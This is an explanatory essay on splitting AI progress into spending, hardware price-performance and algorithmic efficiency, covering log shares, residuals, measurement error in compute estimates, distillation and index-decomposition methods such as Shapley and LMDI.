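# What multiplicative decompositions of AI progress can and cannot tell forecasters

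## What does it mean to split AI progress into factors?

A multiplicative decomposition writes one quantity as the product of several others. Demographers and energy analysts have used such decompositions for decades, and AI forecasters now use them too. In AI forecasting, the product is some measure of AI progress, and the factors are usually the money developers spend, the computing power a dollar buys, and how well developers turn computing power into a capable model. If each factor grows by some multiple every year, the product of those multiples is the yearly growth of the whole, and forecasters may be tempted to say which factor was responsible.

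### From money to training compute

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, until it predicts text well. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

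More compute improves prediction in a fairly regular way, and researchers call the formulas for this regularity scaling laws. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used one:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before its later training stages. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. If α is 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by only about a fifth. Compute therefore has to keep multiplying for the loss to keep falling at a decent pace. Loss is not the same as usefulness, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says it can forecast how strong a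 model will be after pretraining.

Training compute is itself a product:

spending × operations per dollar = training compute

The second factor is hardware price-performance, or operations per dollar. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, used the relation between spending, price-performance and training compute as a cross-check. Spending was growing by about 2.6× a year and operations per dollar by about 1.35×, which together imply that compute was growing by about 3.5× a year. The published trend for the largest training runs was higher, at 4.5×, partly because runs were getting longer, which lets the same chips perform more operations. Redwood Research did not expect runs to keep getting longer. The comparison is useful because forecasters can, at least in principle, measure spending, prices and compute separately and see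 whether they agree.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a given level of performance requires less training compute, so it can be tracked by holding performance fixed and measuring the fall in compute. OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 3.1 teraflop/s-days to train (one such unit is a trillion operations a second for a whole day). By 2019, a newer design called EfficientNet matched AlexNet's performance with 0.069 teraflop/s-days, a 44-fold reduction. OpenAI compared adjusting compute for these gains to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

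That 44 is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. The gain is always relative to a stated older method, called the reference algorithm. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain. This is roughly how much compute the reference algorithm would have needed to do as well.

training compute × algorithmic efficiency = effective compute

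Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains the gain from a better method with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain. A single number can describe the shift only if the new curve runs parallel to the old one. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that assuming parallel curves is a simplification. If the slopes differ, the gain depends on how much compute the developer has.

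Ho and colleagues make a similar simplification in their main statistical model. They replace N and D in the scaling law with "effective" parameters and data, each equal to the real amount times an exponential in the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute comes out as C · exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)). The efficiency term depends only on the date, not on spending or C. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out data nearly as well. The good fit of the simple version is therefore weak evidence that efficiency depends only on the date.

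The term "algorithmic efficiency" is also rather loose, because it usually covers gains from better training data as well as better model design. Either can reduce the compute a model needs, and the method of Ho and colleagues cannot separate the two. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate them by training small models on different pairings of public model recipes and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found a gain of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from the recipes.

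### Why forecasters take logarithms

Suppose that in one year training compute grows 4× and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, so effective compute grows 12×. Ordinary percentages can't tell us how much of that growth came from compute. Compute rose by 300 per cent and efficiency by 200 per cent, but effective compute rose by 1,100 per cent, which leaves 600 percentage points that belong to neither factor on its own.

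The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so nothing is left over:

log 12 = log 4 + log 3

The total gain is 3.58 doublings, 2 from compute and 1.58 from efficiency. Compute's log share is 2 divided by 3.58, or 56 per cent, and efficiency's is 44 per cent. The base of the logarithm does not affect the shares. When growth is steady, a factor's log share is its growth rate as a fraction of the total growth rate.

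The same method works for a longer chain. Redwood Research guessed that algorithmic progress was running at about 4.5× a year in 2025, which multiplied by 3.5× for compute gives about 16×. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 35 per cent of that growth, cheaper operations for 11 per cent, and algorithms for the rest, a little over half. The method also works for longer periods. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 physical compute grew about a million-fold and better algorithms were worth another 22,000×, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. They credit "slightly under two-thirds" of this to compute, though the rounded figures give 58 per cent. They also warn that no gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, appears directly in their data. They got the number by applying a fitted annual rate to the whole period.

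A log share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100 per cent. If compute halved while efficiency tripled, effective compute would grow 1.5×, and the log shares would be 271 per cent for efficiency and minus 171 per cent for compute. These values are valid because a log share is a ratio of growth rates, not a portion of a physical quantity.

### An identity, a residual and a testable claim

The formula for effective compute looks a lot like formulas from other fields. Some of those formulas are true by definition and others could turn out to be false, but the two kinds are easy to confuse because all of them are written as products.

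Energy analysts break down carbon dioxide emissions with the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × (income ÷ population) × (energy ÷ income) × (emissions ÷ energy)

The repeated terms cancel, leaving emissions = emissions, so no data could contradict the equation. It is still useful because people measure population, income, energy use and emissions, and the ratios between them are easier to think about than total emissions.

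The Kaya identity is a more detailed form of an equation that Paul Ehrlich and John Holdren proposed in the early 1970s, during an argument about population growth: environmental impact = population × affluence × technology, where affluence means economic activity per person. Dietz and Rosa (1994) explain in *Rethinking the Environmental Impacts of Population, Affluence and Technology* that researchers typically gather data on impact, population and affluence, then solve for technology by division. They cite the biologist Barry Commoner's study of synthetic pesticides in the United States between 1950 and 1967. Pesticide use grew 3.66×, population 1.30×, crop production per person 1.05×, and pesticide per unit of crops, the technology term, 2.68×. The last three figures multiply to the first. In logarithms, technology accounts for 76 per cent of the growth, and Commoner put most of the blame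 on it. Ehrlich and Holdren replied that some of what he had attributed to technology was due to population or affluence. The equation could not settle the dispute because it balances whichever side is right.

The technology term in that example is a residual, meaning that analysts calculate it as whatever the measured factors leave unexplained. Gans and Jöst (2005) note in *Decomposing the Impact of Population Growth on Environmental Deterioration* that such a term includes more than technology in the ordinary sense. If an economy moves from steelmaking into banking, its emissions per dollar fall even if no steel mill becomes cleaner.

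Algorithmic efficiency is also a residual, but analysts have less data to calculate it from. Commoner had a figure for pesticide use, but effective compute can't be measured directly, so analysts have to infer the total as well as the missing factor. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how an AI company would probably do this. The company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶, dividing by the 3 × 10²⁵ it actually used gives an efficiency gain of about 3×.

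That 3× includes the effect of everything that made the 2026 model better, apart from the extra operations, as well as any mistakes. If an outside analyst believed that the run had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, they would calculate a gain of 5×. If the 2025 curve bends beyond the range the company tested, the gain is wrong by however much the curve bends. The factors still multiply to the total in both cases, because efficiency is defined as whatever number makes them do so.

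A production function is different, because it can fail. It relates inputs to output in a way that observation might contradict. Dietz and Rosa turn the population equation into one by attaching exponents and an error term:

I = a · Pᵇ · Aᶜ · Tᵈ · e

The original equation is the special case in which all five lower-case letters equal 1. The exponents are elasticities: b is the percentage change in impact that goes with a one per cent change in population. In a later study of 111 countries, which Gans and Jöst describe, Dietz and Rosa left technology to the error term and estimated an exponent of 1.149 for population and 1.084 for income per person. Both are close to 1, but they might not have been, and that is what makes the exercise a test. (It still treats population as independent of income, which Gans and Jöst think unlikely.)

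AI forecasting also uses production functions. The scaling law is one, since a developer can use it to predict a model's loss before training the model, then train it and check the prediction. Davidson discusses another, for research, which depends on a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. When r is calculated for a past period, it only summarizes those two growth rates. It becomes a claim about the world when a forecaster assumes that r would stay the same with far more research effort and no new hardware.

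### Four uses of the same product

The most modest use of a factor split is to describe past growth, for example by dividing last year's 12× growth in effective compute into its parts. Gans and Jöst point out that for this purpose, treating the factors as independent is only a technical assumption, which lets the analyst give each factor its own growth rate. Such a description does not commit the analyst to a theory, but it also explains nothing, because it "does not exclude any conceivable development of the variables".

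People also use the split to assign credit. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how much of the improvement in leading models came from more training compute and how much from better software, and concludes that the same capability needs about six times less compute each year. A sentence such as "56 per cent of the growth came from compute" may mean only that the logarithm of compute growth is 56 per cent of the logarithm of total growth. Or it may make the much stronger claim that this share of the growth would not have happened without the extra compute.

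A third use is extrapolation. At 12× a year, effective compute grows 1,728× in three years if the rates hold. But the rates may change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Extrapolation does not require the factors to be independent, however. If growth in compute has been raising efficiency all along and continues to do so, the forecast will still be right.

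The most demanding use of a decomposition is to predict what happens when somebody intervenes on one factor. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that AI companies devote to making models more capable. They need a definition of such work under which a substantial cut in its compute would substantially slow AI progress. Predicting the size of the slowdown requires reasoning about a counterfactual, a situation that differs from the actual one in some stated respect and in everything that follows from that difference.

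Suppose a rule had held compute flat in the year when compute grew 4× and efficiency 3×. If efficiency would have tripled anyway, growth would have been 3× instead of 12×, so the rule would have removed 56 per cent of the growth in log terms. But perhaps researchers find better algorithms by running large experiments, and efficiency would have grown only 1.5× with flat compute. The rule would then have removed 84 per cent. Or perhaps a shortage of compute would have pushed researchers to economise harder, and efficiency would have grown 5×, in which case the rule would have removed 35 per cent. All three possibilities are consistent with the observed growth of 4× and 3×. Forecasters need to know which is true to predict the rule's effect or assign causal credit, but not to describe past growth or extrapolate from it.

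What the counterfactual holds fixed also matters. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that most of the previous two years' progress was algorithmic. It reasoned that a new system with the latest algorithms, but only as much compute as the 2023 model GPT-4, would not be much worse than the best systems of the day. This comparison takes the latest algorithms as given and changes only the size of the final training run. The effect of a cap on compute depends instead on whether anyone would have found those algorithms if nobody had trained anything larger than GPT-4.

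Compute's contribution can also depend on algorithms. Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of nine years' algorithmic gains, by log share, to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They add that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier for developers to use more compute productively. In that case, some of the growth now attributed to compute would have been impossible without the transformer.

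## How is each factor measured, and how reliable are the numbers?

Company accounts, chip sales and price lists give forecasters a fair idea of how fast spending and hardware are growing. There are no similar records for algorithmic efficiency, so analysts have to infer it from how well models perform and how much compute went into training them, and most developers keep the compute figure secret. The growth rate for algorithmic efficiency therefore rests on a handful of guesses and is less reliable than the rates for spending and hardware, even though all three look alike on paper.

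### Spending and training compute

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Those are company-wide totals, which also include the cost of experiments and of running models for customers. The spending factor in the product covers only a single training run, which can be a small fraction of the total. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, or less than half of one per cent of what Anthropic now spends in a year. Anyone who uses the 4× in the product assumes that the final run takes a constant share of the budget, which outsiders can't check.

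Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4× to 6×. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Where a developer publishes the size of a model and its training data, analysts can estimate compute with C ≈ 6ND. Otherwise they may multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed the developer probably achieved. Each of those inputs can be a guess. The largest runs may not produce the most capable models, so the compute trends for the two groups may differ.

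### Hardware growth depends on the workload

Even a count of chips can give more than one growth rate. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total capacity available from all the major chip designers has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Both can be right, because sales surged in 2023 and made the total grow quickly for a while. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to about 2.5× as well.

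Both counts measure arithmetic speed, and running a language model takes more than that. To produce each word fragment, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and when a model occupies several chips they have to exchange intermediate results. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting. Li, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure of speed. ("Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it.)

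Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the new index with chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks as agents) grew 4.6× in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6×. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 cancels out the number of chips, so each unit of arithmetic became about 1.8× as useful for running agents.

The 4.6× rate is the right one for forecasting how many agents companies can run. For the size of the next pretraining run, 2.6× is probably closer, because pretraining processes a lot of text at once and depends more on raw arithmetic. Over three years the two rates compound to 97× and 18×. Training also involves inference, though. In reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes, the model has to generate a great many attempts.

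### Is a coarser number format hardware or software?

The use of 8-bit operations in Li's comparison is a choice that affects the whole decomposition. Chips can calculate faster when each number is stored in fewer bits, but the numbers are rounded more. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes outside estimates of training runs, writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, that older chips usually performed 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but that the ratio is 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips.

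Suppose a developer moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on Rubin chips, keeps the same budget, and loses no quality from the rounding. It can now do 4.4× as many operations. An analyst who counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally will record a 4.4× gain in hardware price-performance and no change in algorithmic efficiency. An analyst who counts chip-hours instead will see the same compute producing a better model, and will record a 4.4× gain in algorithmic efficiency.

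Neither analyst is wrong, because the gain required both chip designers to build faster circuits and researchers to find training methods that work with low-precision numbers. The product is the same under either analyst's accounting. But a forecaster who combines a hardware trend from one source with an efficiency trend from another can miscount the gain. If both trends include the new format, the forecaster counts the gain twice and gets 19× instead of 4.4×. If neither includes it, the forecaster leaves the gain out.

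Better code for running the chips raises a similar problem. It keeps the chips busy more of the time, so each operation costs less, but a model still needs the same number of operations. An analyst who divides operations actually performed by dollars spent will count the improvement as price-performance, while one who uses the speeds on manufacturers' data sheets will miss it.

### Two ways to infer algorithmic efficiency

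Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that estimates from existing models require each model's training compute, capability and release date. Analysts then use these data in one of two ways.

Some studies pick a fixed level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, plot the logarithm of that compute against the date, and fit a line. If a level took 10²⁵ operations in 2023, 2 × 10²⁴ in 2024 and 4 × 10²³ in 2025, the compute required fell 5× a year. OpenAI used this method to compare AlexNet and EfficientNet. The method requires few assumptions, but each line is usually fitted to only a few models. Ho has seen it produce rates of 30,000× and even 5¹²× (about 244 million×) a year.

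The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the systems at once. In a simple version,

K = p · log₂C + q · t + constant

where K is a capability score, C is training compute and t is the date in years. The coefficient p is the number of points that a doubling of compute adds, and q is the number of points that a year of better methods adds at constant compute. To keep K the same a year later, a developer can therefore use q/p fewer doublings of compute, so efficiency grows by 2^(q/p) a year. With p = 3 and q = 6, that is two doublings, or 4×. The fit uses far more data than a line through three points, but the answer depends on the formula being right.

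Both methods need a capability score that works over many years, which is awkward because models soon max out most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The *Rosetta Stone* paper from Epoch AI deals with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that

score = σ(α(K − D))

where D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many of the 1,324 scores come from models that took several of the same tests, the fit can link a model from 2023 to one from 2025 even if they never took the same test.

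This scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers anchor it to one benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The arbitrary unit doesn't affect efficiency estimates, because it cancels in q/p. Reducing capability to one number is a bigger concern. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, so a developer's apparent efficiency depends partly on which tests go into the scale. Developers can also train towards particular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models generalise to some extent.

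Measuring progress by pretraining loss avoids having to choose benchmarks but misses everything that happens after pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic data in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, because o3 had gone through much more reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has recently been falling faster without an equal acceleration in capability scores. Researchers do not agree on why.

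### From 1.7× to 60× a year

OpenAI's image-recognition study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found a 44-fold gain over seven years, or 1.7× a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for language models over nine years, or about 3× a year. In 2025 Aaron Scher held capability fixed at several levels of a combined benchmark score and got around 60× a year, or 44× a year after leaving out some doubtful models. The compute requirement fell by between 17× and 26× a year at three of his levels but by about 3,000× a year at another, so the average depends heavily on how one weights the levels.

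| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models' pretraining loss | about 3× |
| Scher (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 44× to 60× |
| Epoch AI (December 2025) | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | about 6× |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) | Capability, counting all training compute | about 10× |

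The table is poor evidence that progress has sped up, because nearly every row measures something different. Ho's 10× a year is his best guess after reviewing published estimates that range from about 1.1× to 300×. He gives an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50× and adds that his answer might change from day to day. He finds it helpful to compare GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Converting the difference in scores into compute, based on how the two are related among OpenAI's models, gives 2× to 5× a year.

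Ho is also uneasy about his own number. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year its methods should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs aren't all that different. At 50× a year, they should be 16 billion times more efficient. He suspects that better data explains much of the gain, and that some methods help more at larger scale.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating these gains as one steady exponential. He argues that similar-looking rates often measure different things, such as the compute needed to train a model and the price of running one. Some of the biggest gains came from changes that developers can make only once, like adopting the transformer, and ordinary code optimisation has a limit. If he is right, a past average of 3× a year is a poor guide to the next five years.

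The exchange under Byrnes's post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, changed part of his case. He welcomed data showing that developers had been using a roughly constant fraction of their chips' speed, and he rewrote the post. Researchers who had tried to account for the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues also pointed out that both papers stop in 2023. Neither paper covers newer optimisers, longer contexts or reinforcement learning, so they can't show that the supply of new ideas has run out or that the old rate has continued.

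### When better developers also buy more compute

The simple formula above treats all developers as using the same methods on a given date. Ho made this assumption in one of his papers and now calls it "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that it can greatly bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

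For example, suppose again that capability rises 12 points a year and compute grows 4×, or two doublings. If each doubling is really worth 3 points, compute supplies 6 points and better methods supply the other 6, so efficiency is also growing 4× a year.

Now suppose that developers with twice the compute also tend to have better researchers, who add 1 extra point. An analyst who compares developers on the same date will see 4 points for each doubling of compute and credit all 4 to compute. The analyst will then attribute 8 points of the year's 12-point gain to compute and only 4 to better methods. Since the analyst equates 4 points with one doubling, they will conclude that efficiency grew 2×.

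The bias reverses if developers with less compute have better methods, perhaps because they had to use compute efficiently. The analyst then measures a gain of only 2 points per doubling of compute, and so attributes 4 points a year to compute. That leaves 8 points for better methods, equal to four doublings, or 16×. An error of one point per doubling therefore gives an estimate of 2× in one direction and 16× in the other. Adding more models of the same kind would not help. The analyst would need to compare runs in which the same developer kept its methods fixed and varied only the compute.

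### Catching up and moving the frontier

A trend line for a fixed capability starts with the first model to reach that level. Later developers know the level is possible, can copy any published methods and may be able to learn directly from the first model. The line therefore measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how much less compute a new record takes than it would have taken with last year's methods.

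Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can make catch-up look very fast because those outputs are often easier to learn from than ordinary text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training, this is a thirty- to fortyfold gain in compute efficiency. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and training both took 103 per cent of BERT's compute.

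Leaving out the cost of the teacher model is reasonable for a company that wants a cheap copy, since somebody has already paid it, but makes no sense for a company trying to build the world's most capable model, because it has no better teacher to learn from. If catch-up efficiency grows 50× a year, frontier efficiency 4× and compute 5×, a forecaster who uses the catch-up rate will expect effective compute at the frontier to grow 250× a year instead of 20×.

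Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the fast rates, because some studies found very fast rates even after excluding models known to be distilled. Other distilled models may have remained in their data, however. Prices show a similar spread. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level. Those prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so they are an even less direct measure of frontier efficiency.

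### Anthropic's disclosure and the residual

The compute figures might be far off. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心 reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate the figure and that many of the models took far less. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

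Ethan Mollick, quoted by Simon Willison, said that Anthropic contacted him after he wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company told him that Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

After the new disclosure, Nesov lowered his estimate of the compute used to train the Claude Opus 4 models from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to about 7 × 10²⁵. He had inferred the models' size from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, and guessed that they had about 650 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter. He now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely. Any error in the parameter count enters this kind of outside estimate twice, because the formula 6ND multiplies parameters by training tokens, and the number of tokens is itself estimated from the number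 of parameters.

His estimate of operations fell about fourfold, but his estimate of the hardware only halved, from 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. The difference arises because he now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which take about twice as much chip time per operation as the format he had assumed.

If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they will underestimate its efficiency. Suppose a model performs as well as the reference algorithm would with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. If outsiders think the model used 3 × 10²⁶, they will calculate an efficiency gain of 10×. If it actually used 10²⁶, the gain was 30×.

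What this does to a growth rate depends on when the error began. Say that effective compute grew 900× in two years, and that outsiders had the first run right but overestimated the latest one threefold:

| Over two years | Outside estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 25× (5× a year) | 8.3× (2.9× a year) |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 36× (6× a year) | 108× (10.4× a year) |
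| Compute's log share | 47 per cent | 31 per cent |

This one mistake is as large as the gap between Epoch AI's estimate of 6× and Ho's best guess of 10×. If outsiders had overestimated both runs threefold, the errors would have canceled and the growth rates would have been correct. Anthropic has not published the per-model figures that would show which is closer to the truth.

The disclosure also doesn't cover every important model. Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, which could include Anthropic's largest models, and he guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He also suspects that one of the Opus models learned partly from a larger Claude model. If so, a total for the Opus model alone leaves out the larger model's compute, just as the 3 per cent figure for DistilBERT leaves out the compute of its teacher.

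Random errors in outsiders' compute estimates also bias the result, even if the estimates are right on average. They make the fitted gain in capability from each doubling of compute too low. Suppose that in the earlier example it drops from 3 points to 2.4. The year's two doublings of compute then account for only 4.8 of the 12 points gained, and the remaining 7.2 look like three doublings of efficiency. Efficiency appears to grow 8× a year when it actually grows 4×. Overestimating compute for only the latest runs instead makes efficiency growth look too slow, and published estimates probably contain some of both errors.

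## Is there one right way to divide the credit?

There is one right way to divide the credit if the factors only multiply and the analyst measures growth in logarithms. Take again the year in which training compute grows 4× and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. If compute changes first, effective compute goes from 1 to 4 and then to 12. If efficiency changes first, it goes from 1 to 3 and then to 12. Compute multiplies the total by 4 either way, so its log share is 56 per cent in both cases.

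People often want an answer in ordinary units, though. A government may ask how many tonnes of carbon dioxide came from economic growth, and a logarithm doesn't answer that. In ordinary units, effective compute grew by 11, from 1 to 12, and the split depends on which factor changes first. Compute adds 3 if it changes first and 9 if it changes last, and efficiency adds the rest. Compute therefore gets either 27 or 82 per cent of the credit.

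Effective compute can be drawn as the area of a rectangle whose width is compute and whose height is efficiency. If the rectangle grows from 1 by 1 to 4 by 3, widening the original square adds 3 to the area, and making the original square taller adds 2. The other 6 comes from the corner, which exists only because both sides grew. The two orders differ only in which factor gets credit for the corner.

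The corner is more than half of total growth at AI's growth rates, but it hardly matters when growth is slow. If compute had grown by 4 per cent and efficiency by 3 per cent, the total would have grown by 7.12 per cent, and the corner would have been 0.12 percentage points of that. Many economic quantities change by a few per cent a year, so analysts who compare neighbouring years can often accept the ambiguity.

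### What to do with the corner

In *A survey of index decomposition analysis in energy and environmental studies*, Ang and Zhang trace this way of dividing up growth to the late 1970s, when researchers first used it to study how changes in product mix affected industrial energy demand. To write down energy analysts' remedies, let x be compute, z efficiency and V = xz effective compute. 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the year, and Δ is the change between them.

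The simplest remedy is to leave the corner as a separate interaction term:

ΔV = Δx·z₀ + x₀·Δz + Δx·Δz = 3 + 2 + 6

This avoids deciding who gets the corner, but it leaves 55 per cent of the growth with neither factor. It also assumes that the starting year is the right place to measure from. Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), in *Structural decomposition techniques*, give an equally valid version that measures from the end:

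ΔV = Δx·z₁ + x₁·Δz − Δx·Δz = 9 + 8 − 6

The interaction is now minus 6, although nothing about the year has changed.

Another remedy is to average over the possible orders:

compute's credit = ½(Δx·z₀ + Δx·z₁) = ½(3 + 9) = 6

efficiency's credit = ½(x₀·Δz + x₁·Δz) = ½(2 + 8) = 5

This is the Shapley method, named after a 1953 rule in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It assumes that every order deserves equal weight. With two factors, this means splitting the corner equally between them. One energy analyst defended this on the principle that factors should share equally in whatever they create jointly. De Boer and Rodrigues (*Decomposition analysis*, 2019) trace the two-factor formula back to a 1920 paper on the cost of living and show that several later researchers arrived at the same method under other names.

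The third remedy uses the logarithmic mean, an average of two different positive numbers a and b:

L(a, b) = (a − b) ÷ ln(a/b)

The logarithmic mean Divisia index, or LMDI, multiplies this average by the logarithm of each factor's growth:

compute's credit = L(V₁, V₀) · ln(x₁/x₀) = 4.43 × 1.386 = 6.14

efficiency's credit = L(V₁, V₀) · ln(z₁/z₀) = 4.43 × 1.099 = 4.86

For a single product, LMDI therefore just converts log shares into units, so a 56 per cent share of 11 units becomes 6.14 units. It assumes that equal logarithmic growth deserves equal credit.

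LMDI in effect assumes that compute and efficiency both grew at a steady rate all year. Suppose they did, and an analyst splits the growth month by month. The corner in each month is small, so the order matters much less. Changing compute first every month credits it with 5.9 units over the year, and changing it last credits it with 6.4. As the steps get shorter, both numbers approach LMDI's 6.14. But if compute had made its whole jump in January and efficiency in December, the same procedure would credit compute with 3 units, because that is what compute added at the time.

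| Rule | Compute | Efficiency | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change compute first | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Change compute last | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep an interaction term | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Average over orders (Shapley) | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Logarithmic mean (LMDI) | 6.14 | 4.86 | 0 |

LMDI has become the standard choice in energy work. Beng Wah Ang, who helped develop it, compared the available methods in 2004 and concluded that it was the best. His follow-up, *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005), is a practical guide to the method. The International Energy Agency (2019) uses it to estimate energy savings from efficiency. By 2015, according to Ang's *LMDI decomposition approach*, policymakers were interested in using such methods to track the energy efficiency of whole economies.

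LMDI is popular partly because it is easy to compute, but it can't handle a quantity that changes sign, such as a company's yearly change in unsold stock. One multiplicative version also gives odd answers when every part of a total grows by the same percentage. De Boer and Rodrigues applied it to Dutch carbon dioxide emissions in 2004 and 2005, when the variable for the size of the economy grew by 2.01 per cent. That variable is the same for every industry, so its effect should be 2.01 per cent everywhere, but for electricity and gas the method gave 1.19 per cent. Another version fixes this, but combining industries in two stages can then give a different answer from combining them in one. None of the three ratio methods that De Boer and Rodrigues compare has all the properties they would like.

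Economists call these methods "ideal" because they treat the factors alike and leave no remainder, but the credits they assign may not be the factors' true effects.

Suppose again that efficiency would have tripled even with flat compute. Effective compute would then have ended the year 9 units lower without the growth in compute, and 8 units lower without the growth in efficiency. These losses add up to 17, although total growth was only 11, because each loss includes the whole corner. Credits that add up to 11 therefore can't match both losses. Eliminating the leftover term is a bookkeeping choice that adds no information about causes. Even in this simple case, a forecaster who reads compute's Shapley credit of 6 as the effect of freezing compute would underestimate the loss by a third.

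### How much the answers vary in practice

Energy analysts usually work with a sum of products rather than a single product. National emissions, for example, are the sum of each industry's output multiplied by its emissions per unit of output. How to divide the credit for a change in such a sum can be ambiguous even when the change is expressed as a ratio.

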